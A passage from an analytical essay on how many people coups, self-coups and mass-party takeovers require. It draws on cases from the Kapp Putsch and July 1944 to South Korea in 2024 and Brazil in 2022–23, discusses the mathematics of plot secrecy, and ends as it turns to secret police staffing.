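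Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found a similar pattern in their own list of 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017. Officers in the political elite succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, while other officers succeeded in 29%. Albrecht and colleagues classified officers by whether they already had a share in political power, rather than strictly by rank, so they count Egypt's 1952 coup as the work of outsiders even though a general took part. Generals were among the plotters in 49 of their outsider coups and absent from 40 of their insider coups.

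### Loyalty, ideology and firepower

The link between rank and success fits Singh's theory, but it also fits the view of coups as battles. The review *Seizing Power* (Sutton 2016) points out that higher rank may simply bring more hard power, since a general commands more soldiers than a captain. The failed Soviet coup of 1991 counts somewhat against this explanation. The coup's leaders had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, but his side persuaded the army and public that the plotters were weak and their troops were deserting. The plotters called off an attack on the parliament because they were nearly certain that their soldiers would disobey. But this is only one case, and in most coups the leaders with higher rank also have stronger reputations and more troops.

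Singh's other statistical evidence is that coups are more likely to succeed where earlier ones have succeeded. He thinks a record of success leads officers to expect the next coup to succeed too. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, doubts that past failures would discourage officers much, because they can easily blame the previous plotters' incompetence.

Rabinowitz also disputes Singh's interpretation of one of the Ghanaian cases. In 1967 plotters gained control of the messages going out to the army, and senior officers hesitated to oppose them. The attempt ended when mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters. Singh presents this as evidence that information matters, but Rabinowitz thinks loyalty decided the outcome.

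The theory could account for a loyal officer as one with a very high threshold, but this would make it harder to test, because we could explain any outcome afterwards by giving the officers suitable thresholds. Measuring thresholds before a coup would make the theory easier to test, but is hardly practical.

Orbach accepts the general theory but thinks Singh is wrong to dismiss ideology. In February 1936 junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo and killed several political and military leaders. In the first hours the army's leadership was divided, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put the rebellion down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. Most officers regarded him as divine, so no one with influence could keep supporting the rebels, and the rebellion ended within days. In this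 case the officers came to expect the same outcome because they already agreed on whom to obey.

Orbach adds that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana and that Singh's statistics begin in 1950, which leaves out interwar Europe, China and Japan. He and Rabinowitz both cite Turkey in 2016, where the rebels seized a major broadcaster and still failed. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, all the main opposition parties denounced the coup, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach doubts that a single broadcast can now convince a country that a coup is over, because so many other channels are available.

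These objections are compatible with the idea that undecided officers follow the side they expect to win, but they show that the theory is weaker at explaining where those expectations come from. Loyalty, ideology and firepower all influence them before anyone makes an announcement.

### Counting the people who must acquiesce

Civilians as well as soldiers can stop a coup. Besides the 9,500 soldiers who stayed out of the way, Ghana's new rulers needed clerks to process payments, technicians to keep the power on and local officials to carry out instructions. *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (Zunes, 2017) distinguishes physical control of government buildings, which a small force can win in a night, from political control of the state, which requires such people to cooperate.

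The Kapp Putsch in Germany in March 1920 is the classic case of a coup that met little military resistance but failed to win civilian cooperation. Soldiers, veterans and right-wing civilians led by Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz occupied Berlin, and almost all the military either supported them or stayed neutral. By the standards of most coups, they had won. The elected government fled to Stuttgart and called a general strike, which the trade unions and the main parties of the centre and left supported.

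Up to 12 million people stopped work, about a fifth of the population. Berlin's gas, water and electricity supplies collapsed. The banks refused to give money to the new rulers, who reportedly could not even find secretaries to type their memos. Kapp could appoint new ministers, but he had no way to replace the people who ran the capital's power stations, and the putsch failed within days.

The case fits poorly with Singh's view that civilians matter in a coup only if they can influence officers, though his data begin 30 years later. The case also shows that the number of people who must acquiesce depends on the economy. A similar strike would have put much less pressure on a government in a mostly agricultural country, where few people depended on power stations or banks.

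In April 1961 four French generals used a regiment to take over government offices in Algiers. They wanted to prevent President de Gaulle from negotiating Algeria's independence, and they planned to seize Paris next. About half a million French soldiers, more than half of the armed forces, were in Algeria. If those soldiers had followed the generals, the coup would have been formidable.

De Gaulle appealed to the country to resist, and on 24 April workers in France held a one-hour general strike. Hundreds of people took vehicles to airfields to block the runways. In Algeria, most conscripts stayed in their barracks despite orders to mobilise. Pilots flew more than half the fighters and transport aircraft back to France, and other planes developed mysterious faults. Mid-ranking officers misplaced orders and slowed communications, while some civil servants went on strike or hid files. The Algiers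 police changed sides, and by the evening of 25 April the coup leaders had fled.

Zunes treats this as a victory for civil resistance, but the refusals of conscripts, pilots and officials in Algeria probably did more damage to the coup than the strike, which lasted only an hour and took place across the Mediterranean. Those refusals fit Singh's theory well. After de Gaulle's speech, every conscript knew that others had heard the same appeal, and the strike was public evidence that many people intended to act on it.

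The 1991 coup attempt in Moscow can also be read in two ways. Zunes emphasises the tens of thousands of people in the streets, the 200,000 protesters in Leningrad and the state media staff who defied orders and broadcast Yeltsin's speeches. But he acknowledges that most Russians ignored the call for a general strike. The crowds were small for a country of that size, and they may have mattered mainly because they made the plotters and their soldiers doubt that the coup would work.

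Civil resistance can also fail. Zunes describes large campaigns that did not reverse coups in Honduras in 2009 and the Maldives in 2012. His publisher, the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, promotes civil resistance, and he chose his 12 main cases to illustrate different situations, so we can't use them to estimate how often it works or the minimum number of resisters it needs. A few hundred people in a central bank or an airbase may matter more than several thousand marchers, and we can rarely tell in advance which people a coup can do without.

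### How rival forces raise the number needed

Rulers who fear a coup can try to make it harder for plotters to obtain acquiescence. Quinlivan uses the term coup-proofing for the measures a regime takes to keep its own soldiers from overthrowing it. He found the same broad pattern in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Rulers gave the most sensitive posts to people with family, ethnic or religious ties to them, built a second army alongside the regular one, and set up several security agencies that watched the soldiers and one another. They also encouraged professional expertise in the regular army and spent heavily on all these measures.

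In Quinlivan's account, the second army has to be large, loyal and close enough to fight disloyal troops near the centres of power, but it does not have to be able to win a civil war. It should also answer to the ruler through a separate chain of command. Saudi Arabia's National Guard had eight brigades in the late 1990s, against nine in the regular army, and some of its main garrisons stood between the army and the capital. Iraq had six Republican Guard divisions and 18 regular ones, as well as smaller special units. In 1980 Saddam Hussein sent the Republican Guard, then a single brigade, to fight in Iran, but he soon ordered one of its units back to protect the regime.

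Plotters need more people when they face a force of this kind, because they have to defeat it, win it over or persuade it to stand aside. Its presence also makes everyone else more cautious. In the original ten-unit example, suppose that a loyal guard near the palace leads each commander to lower his estimate of success by ten percentage points. With one unit in revolt, the estimate is now zero, so even the commander with a 5% threshold stays in his barracks. Recruiting the most willing commanders beforehand does not start a cascade either. Two units in revolt give an estimate of 10% when the next commander needs 15%, three give 20% when the next needs 25%, and so on, so the plotters would have to win over all nine in advance. The only shortcut is to start with the commander whose threshold is 85%, after which the other eight would follow, but he is the hardest to recruit.

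That army was unusually sensitive, so a real guard would rarely have such a complete effect, though the effect would be in the same direction. The political scientist Erica De Bruin, who has studied rival forces across many countries, argues that they make coups more likely to fail but don't necessarily deter people from attempting them.

Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Assad carried out the last of them and then ruled for three decades. Coup-proofing was probably not the only reason he lasted, since oil money, repression and party organisation changed over the same period, and coups became less common in other Arab states too.

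Coup-proofing also increases the number of people the ruler needs. Quinlivan calculates that a community must have more than 70,000 members to fill a division with 10,000 men aged 20 to 39, even if every man of that age serves. Hussein's tribe made up about 0.1% of Iraq's roughly 22 million people, or about 22,000 people, of whom only about 3,000 were men of the right age. He could staff a bodyguard from his tribe, but to fill six divisions he had to recruit from much larger groups, whose loyalty was less certain.

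### How many people can keep a secret

Plotters who must win over several units and a palace guard before they act have to tell more people, and each of those people might talk. If each person who knows has the same probability p of leaking the plan before the coup begins, and they decide independently, a plot known to n people stays secret with probability

(1 − p)^n

| Chance that each person leaks | 10 people know | 100 people know | 500 people know |
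|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | almost zero |

If each person has a 1% chance of leaking the plan, the chance of keeping it secret falls below half at 69 people. These figures cover only people who know the plan in advance, not soldiers who learn its purpose at the palace gate. A general who confides in ten colleagues and then gives orders to 3,000 soldiers is therefore much safer than a sergeant who has to persuade 60 men one at a time. This may be another reason coups from the top succeed more often.

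The formula's accuracy depends on the value of p, and reliable estimates of p are scarce. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate it from three scandals that insiders exposed. He wanted to judge whether thousands of people could have kept quiet about a faked moon landing.

| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
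|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency internet surveillance (PRISM) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, which withheld syphilis treatment | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensic science failures | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes assumed that a single leak ends a conspiracy and that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each scandal came out. Using the lowest of the three rates, he concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable.

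The estimates depend heavily on how many people are assumed to have known. The figure of 30,000 is the National Security Agency's entire staff, most of whom presumably knew nothing about the programme. Grimes chose high numbers because they lower the estimated leak rate per person, which makes secrets look easier to keep. If only 300 people knew, the true rate would be about 100 times higher.

Critics also attacked the mathematics. Robbins (2017) called the research flawed in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), Richard Tol pointed out that statisticians had published models with changing risks in 1972. Another comment there described the values Grimes used as "completely unsupportable".

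In one of Grimes's examples, the probability that a leak has occurred rises to 38% after 29 years and then falls as the conspirators die. The fall is an error, because their deaths can't undo a leak that has already happened. His later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, avoids this by adding up the risk over time.

That version has another problem. Grimes uses the yearly probability of at least one leak, 1 − (1 − p)^N, as if it were the average number of leaks per year. A probability cannot exceed 1, so beyond a certain point extra conspirators hardly increase the risk he calculates. For 500 people who each have a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the simple formula gives a 0.7% chance that the secret survives the year, while Grimes's gives 37%. The error is small when few leaks are likely, but it makes very large conspiracies look safer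 than his assumptions imply.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes a more basic objection, taken partly from the philosopher David Coady. Nobody can count the conspiracies that have stayed secret, so nobody knows what share of all conspiracies fail. A leak may also do no harm if people dismiss it as a rumour, and many conspiracies need to stay secret only for a while. The last point applies especially to coups, whose organisers usually announce themselves once they have acted.

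Coup plots probably leak at much higher rates than Grimes's, because an officer who reports a plot may earn a promotion and one who keeps quiet may face execution, whereas people who expose their own agencies often lose their jobs. Even at the highest of Grimes's rates, 500 plotters would have only about a 1% chance of a leak in a month, so secrecy would hardly limit the size of a plot.

There is some evidence that plots leak. Version 2.1.3 of the Cline Center list has 205 coup conspiracies, 352 failed attempts and 443 successful coups. Taken at face value, about four in five plots stayed secret long enough to begin. If each member had a 1% chance of leaking the plot, that would fit groups of about 23 people. But the list omits plots that nobody discovered, and governments may have invented some of the conspiracies. Others may have collapsed because the plotters quarreled or lost their nerve.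 The 205 cases show that plots often fail before they start, but not how often a leak was the reason.

The result also depends on the assumption that people leak independently. Suppose that in half of all groups nobody would ever talk, while in the other half each member has a 2% chance of leaking. The average is still 1%, but a group of 500 now has a 50% chance of keeping its secret, compared with 0.7% when every member has a 1% chance of leaking. A large plot may therefore be feasible for an unusually close-knit group. But plotters probably approach their most trusted friends first, so the risk per person is likely to rise as the group grows.

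### The plot of July 1944

The German officers' plot against Hitler stayed secret just long enough for the plotters to act, but they then failed to coordinate. Officers and civilians had been conspiring for several years, with changing membership, and there is no firm count of how many people knew. Histories commonly give about 200 executions and 7,000 arrests. But the arrests don't reliably indicate the size of the plot, because the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, also used the occasion to round up old opponents.

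If 200 people had known and each had had a 1% chance of leaking, the secret would have had only a 13% chance of surviving. For it to have had an even chance, each person's chance of leaking would have had to be about 0.35%. The plotters may have been lucky or unusually discreet, or well under 200 people may have known enough to betray the plan.

Some information did leak. In early July the Gestapo arrested two of the civilian conspirators, Julius Leber and Adolf Reichwein, after they had met communists whose group included an informer. Contact with more people had put the plot at risk, as the simple formula would suggest. But the arrests did not expose the plan, and the attempt went ahead about two weeks later, so a single leak did not end the plot in the way Grimes assumes.

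On 20 July Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg's bomb exploded at Hitler's headquarters but failed to kill him. Early that afternoon, while nobody in Berlin could be sure whether Hitler was alive, many officers believed the plotters when they said the whole army had joined them, according to Orbach. The plotters did not gain control of the radio stations. After the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced that Hitler had survived, some of their supporters deserted them. Major Otto Ernst Remer, whose battalion had sealed off the government district, changed sides after speaking to Hitler by telephone.

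Orbach thinks the officers' expectations depended on ideology from the start. Both the plotters and their opponents believed that ordinary soldiers would not follow the generals while Hitler was alive, however badly the war was going. Once people knew that he was alive, claims of universal support in the army stopped being credible. A historian Orbach spoke to described the day as a last vote among the generals, nearly all of whom chose Hitler. But a general who merely expected the coup to fail would have acted the same way as one who supported Hitler.

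Most of the troops who moved in Berlin that day were following an official emergency plan, Valkyrie, and did not know they were taking part in a coup, so they could not betray it. But they also had no commitment to the plotters, and they went back to obeying the government when its orders reached them. Telling them beforehand might have made some more reliable, but it would have given thousands of people the chance to talk.

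## Self-coups and takeovers by mass parties

A president who wants to shut down parliament can give real government orders, whereas the German plotters of July 1944 had to pass off their own orders as the government's. Officers are used to obeying him, and he may be able to get thousands of people to act after confiding in only a few.

A leader attempting a self-coup needs people to carry out orders that they can often tell are illegal. A soldier may see nothing odd in an order to guard a parliament but will probably be suspicious of an order to drag out its members. Constitutions usually specify who may dissolve a parliament or overturn an election, and a police chief who obeys an unlawful order may later go to prison. Some orders need a minister's signature. Judges or legislators can also declare the operation void while it is under way. Officials then have to guess which side their colleagues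 will obey, much as officers do in a military coup.

A leader planning a self-coup can ask his commanders for support beforehand, which gives them time to refuse or expose him, or he can surprise them and find out during the attempt whether they will obey. Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil asked beforehand, while Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea mostly relied on surprise.

### South Korea, December 2024

Yoon declared martial law on television at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. His decree banned all political activity, including sessions of the National Assembly, which the opposition controlled. But the constitution allows a majority of the Assembly's 300 members to end martial law, so 151 of them could lift it if they managed to meet and vote.

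Few people planned Yoon's declaration of martial law. According to The Asia Business Daily's *'Insurrection Ringleader' Yoon Gets Life in First Trial*, the Seoul Central District Court found that Defence Minister Kim Yong-hyun had recommended martial law and ordered the troops out, and that Noh Sang-won, a former military intelligence commander, had worked on detailed plans for using them. Prosecutors alleged that from March 2024 Yoon discussed the idea about ten times with Kim, the head of military counterintelligence and others. The two most senior police officers learned of the plan around three and a half hours before the broadcast, and most of the cabinet only minutes before. There were three core plotters, or perhaps a dozen if people who did less of the planning are counted.

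Investigators and judges disagree about how long the preparations took. A special counsel (an independent prosecutor) concluded that they had begun by October 2023, as Yoon Min-sik (2025) reported in *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial law*. The court thought the measures were too crude to have been planned for that long. Yoon Suk Yeol may have talked about martial law for a year and seriously planned it for a few weeks.

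The idea leaked before Yoon acted on it. Two senior officials reportedly heard him raise it at a dinner in March 2024 and objected. In September, opposition politicians said publicly that he was preparing martial law, and his office called the claim groundless. The leak did the plot little harm because many people took it for a rumour.

South Korea's defence ministry first told parliament that 1,191 military personnel had taken part in the martial law operation of 3 December 2024, 49 of them in an arrest team, according to The Asia Business Daily's *More than 1,000 Soldiers Mobilized Under 'Emergency Martial Law'*. Within a week it had raised the total to about 1,500, according to The Korea Times' *Some 1,500 troops mobilized for Dec. 3 martial law operations* (2024). That was roughly 0.3% of the armed forces. The police sent at least 3,700 officers to the Assembly and to Yongsan, the district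 of the presidential office, according to duty logs cited in The Korea Times' *Police records reveal tense night of martial law deployment* (2024). Together that makes at least 5,200 active participants, though not all of the police were keeping lawmakers out of the Assembly.

Hardly any of the soldiers had agreed to a self-coup. Several said they learned of martial law from the news, and most did not know where they were going until they were on the way. Some were very junior, and Daum's *1,500 troops, 100 military vehicles, 12 helicopters deployed* lists 61 privates among the 211 troops from the command that defends the capital.

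The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In its judgment, published in The Asia Business Daily as *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, it found that he had told the army's special forces to "break down the door and pull out those inside". He called the national police chief six times, and the chief ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly. Kim had the counterintelligence commander look for about 14 people, including the Speaker and party leaders, so that soldiers could arrest them.

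Much of this did not happen, or happened late:

- Officers controlling the airspace over Seoul held up the special forces' helicopters from 22:48 to 23:31 because nobody would tell them the purpose of the flights.
- Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, testified that he told his troops not to enter the chamber.
- Hong Jang-won, deputy director of the intelligence service, refused to help find the politicians.
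- The police chief blockaded the Assembly but, by his own account, ignored a request to track the same people.
- Troops on their way to an election commission building dawdled at rest stops, and some ate noodles at a convenience store after they arrived.

The 43 minutes lost over the airspace may have been decisive. The helicopters reached the Assembly at about 23:50, so without the delay they would have arrived shortly after 23:00, while many lawmakers were still on their way. Lawmakers climbed fences to get past the police, and their staff blocked the doors with furniture and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers. At 01:02 the 190 members present voted unanimously to end martial law. If Yoon's forces had kept out 40 of them, the vote would have failed. The troops began to leave within minutes, and the cabinet lifted martial law at 04:30, six hours after it began.

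The Constitutional Court credited both the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their duties passively. It did not say which mattered more. The two are hard to separate because a crowd gives reluctant soldiers both a reason and an excuse to act slowly.

Accounts of refusal also need some caution, since many come from people who faced prosecution or disgrace. Kwak said he had kept live ammunition from individual soldiers. The trial court credited Yoon with banning it and treated this as a reason for leniency. Both men may have given such an order, but each had an interest in saying so. The timing is firmer evidence because it does not depend on anyone's account of his own motives.

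### The Korean verdicts

In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Kim received 30 years, Noh 18, and three senior police officers between five and 12. The court acquitted two others for lack of evidence that they shared the plan's purpose. Investigators had found that one of them, a colonel, met Noh at a fast-food restaurant two days before martial law to discuss preparations. Convictions are therefore an imperfect count of plotters, because courts require stronger proof of intent than historians do.

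Prosecutors' totals are even less useful. The first special counsel indicted 24 people, or 27 including the cases that military prosecutors handled, according to Financial News' *Special Prosecutor for Insurrection and Treason to Announce Results of 180-Day Investigation* (2025). A later one indicted 58, but The Korea Times' *Special counsel wraps up 180-day probe after indicting Yoon, 57 others* (2026) reports that some were accused over a building contract and other unrelated matters. The 58 also include Cho Tae-yong, the former intelligence director, whom prosecutors accuse of a key role in the insurrection. Cho was reportedly one of the two officials who objected in March 2024, so he, like the police chief, is hard to class as either a participant or a refuser.

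Lower-ranking officers have also gone to prison. In August 2026 a court gave 12 years to the commander of a special forces group that entered the Assembly, as Financial News' *Kim Hyun-tae, former 707th Special Mission Group commander, sentenced to 12 years* (2026) reports. The court that tried Yoon had already ruled that orders from above do not excuse a commander who at least implicitly recognised an insurrection and still carried out a core task. Future officers have a stronger reason to refuse if they believe courts will apply this rule, though courts can do so only if the self-coup fails.

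Most of these cases are still open. An appeal court will rule on Yoon's life sentence on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *Top court to rule on ex-PM's insurrection case over martial law role* (2026). In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence in the first martial-law case against him to reach that court, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). He has also been sentenced to 30 years over drone flights into North Korea, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean ex-President Yoon faces possible election invalidation after suspended sentence upheld* (2026). In November he won a final acquittal on a perjury charge, his first, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026).

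The case of Han Duck-soo, Yoon's prime minister, concerns what an official does after an illegal order. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court sent his 15-year sentence back to a lower court. ABC News' *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-PM* (2026) describes this as overturning his conviction, but Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026) gives a fuller account that is less favourable to him. The judges found him not guilty over what he did before the declaration, such as suggesting a cabinet meeting, but held that he joined the insurrection afterwards, when he pressed ministers to sign the decree and discussed cutting off power and water to news organisations. They evidently regarded the episode as an insurrection, which will not help Yoon's appeal.

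### Brazil, 2022 to 2023

Bolsonaro narrowly lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva but remained president until the end of the year. Thousands of his supporters camped outside army barracks and demanded that the soldiers stop Lula from taking office.

In December Bolsonaro and the heads of the three armed services discussed a draft emergency decree that could have blocked the transfer of power. General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes of the army and Brigadier Carlos Baptista Junior of the air force testified that they had refused to support it. Baptista Junior said that Freire Gomes had threatened to arrest the president, but Freire Gomes said he had only warned Bolsonaro of the legal consequences. Baptista Junior also said that the navy's commander, Admiral Almir Garnier, had offered his forces, which Garnier denied.

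Bolsonaro never issued the decree, so this case gives no count of the people needed to enforce it. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, thousands of people stormed the presidential palace, Congress and the Supreme Court. They held the buildings for a few hours, but no military unit joined them, and police cleared them out the same day.

In February 2025 Brazil's prosecutor general charged 34 people over the plot. The Supreme Court tried 31, convicted 29 and acquitted two. The most important trial ended in September 2025, when the judges convicted Bolsonaro and seven others by four votes to one and sentenced him to 27 years and three months in prison. The prosecution dated the conspiracy to June 2021, more than a year before the election (Miguel 2025, *Bolsonaro es condenado a 27 años y tres meses de cárcel*). Garnier, the only service chief the court convicted, received 24 years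 (Rojas 2026, *Brazil Navy Ex-Chief Gets 24 Years for Coup Plot*).

Not all of the 29 were core plotters. Some had spread false claims about voting machines, and the head of the highway police had set up roadblocks that hindered voters. A count of only those who planned to use the armed forces would be lower. The rioters are a separate and much larger group. ABC News' *Brazil Supreme Court reviews law that would reduce ex-president Bolsonaro's sentence* (2026) mentions more than 450 people jailed over 8 January who could benefit from a new sentencing law.

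Six of the Supreme Court's ten justices had voted to uphold that law by 6 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law* (2026). Voting was due to stay open until 15 December, and nobody yet knew how much shorter his sentence would be.

Both commanders who refused were Bolsonaro's own appointees. He replaced all three service chiefs in 2021 and chose Freire Gomes in 2022. Yoon had also made a close ally defence minister three months before declaring martial law, and Korean opposition politicians counted Kwak among his loyalists. Leaders can misjudge what even the trusted people they put in key posts will do.

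### Peru, 1992

President Alberto Fujimori of Peru had more success. On 5 April 1992 he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts. The constitution let a president dissolve only the lower house, and only after it had voted out three cabinets, which it had not done. His order was therefore at least as plainly illegal as Yoon's.

The small inner circle included Fujimori, his intelligence adviser Vladimiro Montesinos and the army commander, General Nicolás Hermoza. In late 1991 Fujimori had given himself more control over who led the armed forces, and he appointed Hermoza soon afterwards. The military high command publicly backed the takeover within hours. Soldiers with tanks surrounded Congress and the main court building, occupied news organisations and detained politicians and journalists. Histories rarely say how many soldiers took part, and there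 is no reliable figure. Peru's forces had more than 100,000 people, but as in Chile in 1973, the total doesn't show how many took part.

The prime minister resigned in protest, and members of Congress met elsewhere and swore in a vice-president as the lawful head of state. Neither act had much effect, because no important part of the army or civil service obeyed the rival president. In November a group of officers planned to remove Fujimori, and the government arrested them.

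Polls put public support for dissolving Peru's Congress at around 70%, and Fujimori's approval rose from a little over half to about 80%. Peru had suffered hyperinflation and a brutal war with the Shining Path guerrillas, and many people blamed the established parties. Yoon's approval had fallen as low as 17%. Popularity probably made it easier for Peruvian officers and officials to cooperate, but Bolsonaro had just won 49% of the vote and still could not persuade his army commander to support him. Many people who vote for a president would not want him to annul an election.

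After foreign governments cut aid, Fujimori agreed to hold elections for a new assembly, but he stayed in power until 2000 under the constitution it wrote.

### The March on Rome, 1922

Benito Mussolini and Adolf Hitler came to power with the support of mass organisations. Neither had controlled an army or held national office, and each became head of government by lawful appointment after years of violence by his followers. The figures for both cases are approximate and are the ones historians usually give.

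Mussolini's National Fascist Party had around 300,000 members by the autumn of 1922 but only 35 of the 535 seats in parliament. He put four men in charge of a march on Rome while he stayed in Milan. In late October, Fascist squads seized government offices, telephone exchanges and railway stations in many northern and central towns. Perhaps 16,000 men, many of them badly armed, had gathered outside Rome by the morning of 28 October, and the eventual total was probably under 30,000.

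The garrison in Rome had about 28,000 soldiers with artillery and machine guns. Most historians think it could have dispersed the marchers easily. Prime Minister Luigi Facta prepared a martial law decree, but King Victor Emmanuel III refused to sign it. Facta resigned, the king invited Mussolini to form a government, and most of the marchers entered Rome only after that.

Whether the army would fight therefore depended on a single signature. The Fascists' numbers may still have influenced the king. He feared civil war, and according to a much-repeated story, a general told him that the army would do its duty but that it would be better not to test it. He had also heard that his cousin, the Duke of Aosta, might replace him. If there had been only a few hundred Fascists in the country, he would have had no reason to hesitate.

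Mussolini's first cabinet consisted mostly of men from other parties, and in November the lower house gave it a vote of confidence by 306 to 116. At least 270 deputies from outside his party voted for him, some of them no doubt out of fear. He established his dictatorship more than two years later.

### The Nazi takeover, 1933

The Nazis first tried to take power by force. In November 1923, about 2,000 of them marched through Munich, and police stopped them with gunfire. The party had about 55,000 members at the time and roughly 15 times as many by January 1933.

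| Organisation | January 1933 | Later in 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi party | about 850,000 | about 2.5 million (May) |
| SA, its main paramilitary force | about 400,000 | 2 to 3 million (end of year) |
| SS | about 50,000 | about 200,000 (end of year) |
| Auxiliary police in Prussia | none | about 50,000 (from February) |
| German army | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |

Many SA men also belonged to the party, so adding the rows together would count those men twice. Most of the members in the later figures joined after Hitler had gained power, so those figures are a poor guide to how many people he needed to gain it.

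President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. Perhaps ten people arranged the appointment. Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, negotiated with Hitler and persuaded Hindenburg, with help from Hindenburg's son and chief of staff. Alfred Hugenberg brought in the conservative nationalists, and General Werner von Blomberg agreed to become defence minister. They gave the Nazis only three cabinet posts, including Hitler's own, and expected to control him.

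Hindenburg had refused to appoint Hitler chancellor in August 1932, when the SA was at least as large as in January 1933, so its size cannot explain why he changed his mind. But Hitler was a contender for the post only because he led a mass movement. The Nazis had a third of the seats in parliament, and conservatives who wanted to rule without the left needed either those votes or the army.

In late 1932 Papen proposed using the army to govern in breach of the constitution and suppress the parties, which would have been a self-coup. On 2 December Lieutenant Colonel Eugen Ott told the cabinet that, based on a military exercise, the army and police could not cope with a general strike and Nazi and Communist unrest while also guarding the Polish border. Papen lost the cabinet's support and the chancellorship. General Kurt von Schleicher, who had commissioned the exercise, succeeded him, so he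 may have welcomed a pessimistic result. Even so, this is a rare case of leaders abandoning a self-coup at least partly because someone had worked out that they lacked the people for it.

The paramilitaries became far more useful once Hitler was in office. Hermann Göring took charge of the police in Prussia, which had about three-fifths of Germany's population. In February he enrolled some 50,000 auxiliaries, usually broken down as 25,000 from the SA, 15,000 from the SS and 10,000 from the Stahlhelm, a nationalist veterans' league. Former street fighters could now make arrests with state authority. The Gestapo was still being formed and could not have done this on its own.

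The arrests also reduced the number of votes Hitler needed. In March he asked parliament for the power to make laws without it, which required two-thirds of the deputies present. With all 647 present, he would have needed 432 votes. But 81 Communists and 26 Social Democrats were in custody, in hiding or otherwise unable to attend. Only 538 deputies voted, so 359 votes were enough, and he won by 444 to 94. The absences meant that the Catholic Centre Party, with a little over 70 deputies, could no longer defeat the bill by voting against it, as it could have in a full house.

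### Too few participants, or a few refusals?

| Case | Planners | Enforcers | People able to block | What they did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea 2024 | 3 to about 12 | about 1,500 soldiers and at least 3,700 police | 151 lawmakers together; a few commanders | 190 lawmakers voted; several officers refused or delayed | failed in 6 hours |
| Brazil 2022 to 2023 | fewer than the 29 convicted | none ordered out; thousands of rioters later | heads of the armed services, above all the army | 2 of 3 refused | failed |
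| Peru 1992 | a handful | no reliable count | the military high command | supported the president | succeeded |
| Italy 1922 | Mussolini and 4 march leaders | under 30,000 | the king, with 28,000 soldiers in Rome | refused to sign martial law | succeeded |
| Germany 1933 | Hitler and about 10 in the circle around Hindenburg | about 400,000 SA; 50,000 auxiliary police later | the president; the army command | appointed Hitler; went along | succeeded |

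The two takeovers with the most enforcers succeeded, but this is weak evidence that numbers matter, because the enforcers didn't win office by defeating anyone in either case. The marchers outside Rome would probably have lost to the garrison, and Hindenburg had already turned Hitler away once despite the SA. In Brazil, more rioters would hardly have made up for the army's refusal to back the takeover.

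South Korea is the hardest case to classify. A larger force might have kept out the 40 extra lawmakers. But Yoon already had more than 5,000 people on the streets, and about 300 soldiers got inside the Assembly building, where they faced mostly unarmed staff. The soldiers could have reached the chamber if they had been willing to use their weapons. Sending more troops would also have meant telling more commanders, any of whom might have refused. Yoon mainly lacked willing people, and a larger deployment would not necessarily have fixed that.

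The cases suggest that a few refusals in key posts matter more than the total number of participants, but the evidence is thin. There are only five cases, and all are famous. Refusals also get much more attention after an attempt fails, when those who refused are heroes or witnesses, than after one succeeds, when they may be in prison.

A commander may also refuse because he already expects the takeover to fail, and that expectation depends partly on how many soldiers or supporters the leader has. Freire Gomes had to consider whether his own officers would follow him, and Hitler's conservative partners had to consider the SA. If commanders and partners decide this way, the number of soldiers or supporters affects the outcome by influencing a few people's decisions.

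It is also too easy to decide afterwards which posts were key. Peru's prime minister resigned and its Congress swore in a rival president. If Fujimori had fallen, both would probably be on any list of people who could stop a takeover. A better test would fix the list in advance, perhaps the heads of the army, the police and the forces nearest the capital, and then check what each did in a much larger set of cases. The 52 leader-led attempts that Powell and Thyne set aside would be a good place to start.

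## Secret police staff

The Gestapo barely existed when Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, but four years later it employed about 7,000 people. *Watching the Watchers* (Thomson 2024), a study of six communist secret police services, defines secret police as bodies that use violence against challengers to the regime and gather information about them. Many services have also patrolled borders, guarded ministers and spied abroad, which makes their staff totals hard to compare. The best figures come from states that collapsed and left their personnel files behind.

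### Eight services compared

In the table below, only the Stasi's total comes directly from a personnel department's counts. Gieseke (1996) used those counts to reconstruct the Stasi's staffing in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, a handbook from the Stasi Records Archive. The other totals are conventional figures, rounded. The domestic figures are rough estimates that leave out troops, border staff and foreign intelligence where usable numbers for them exist.

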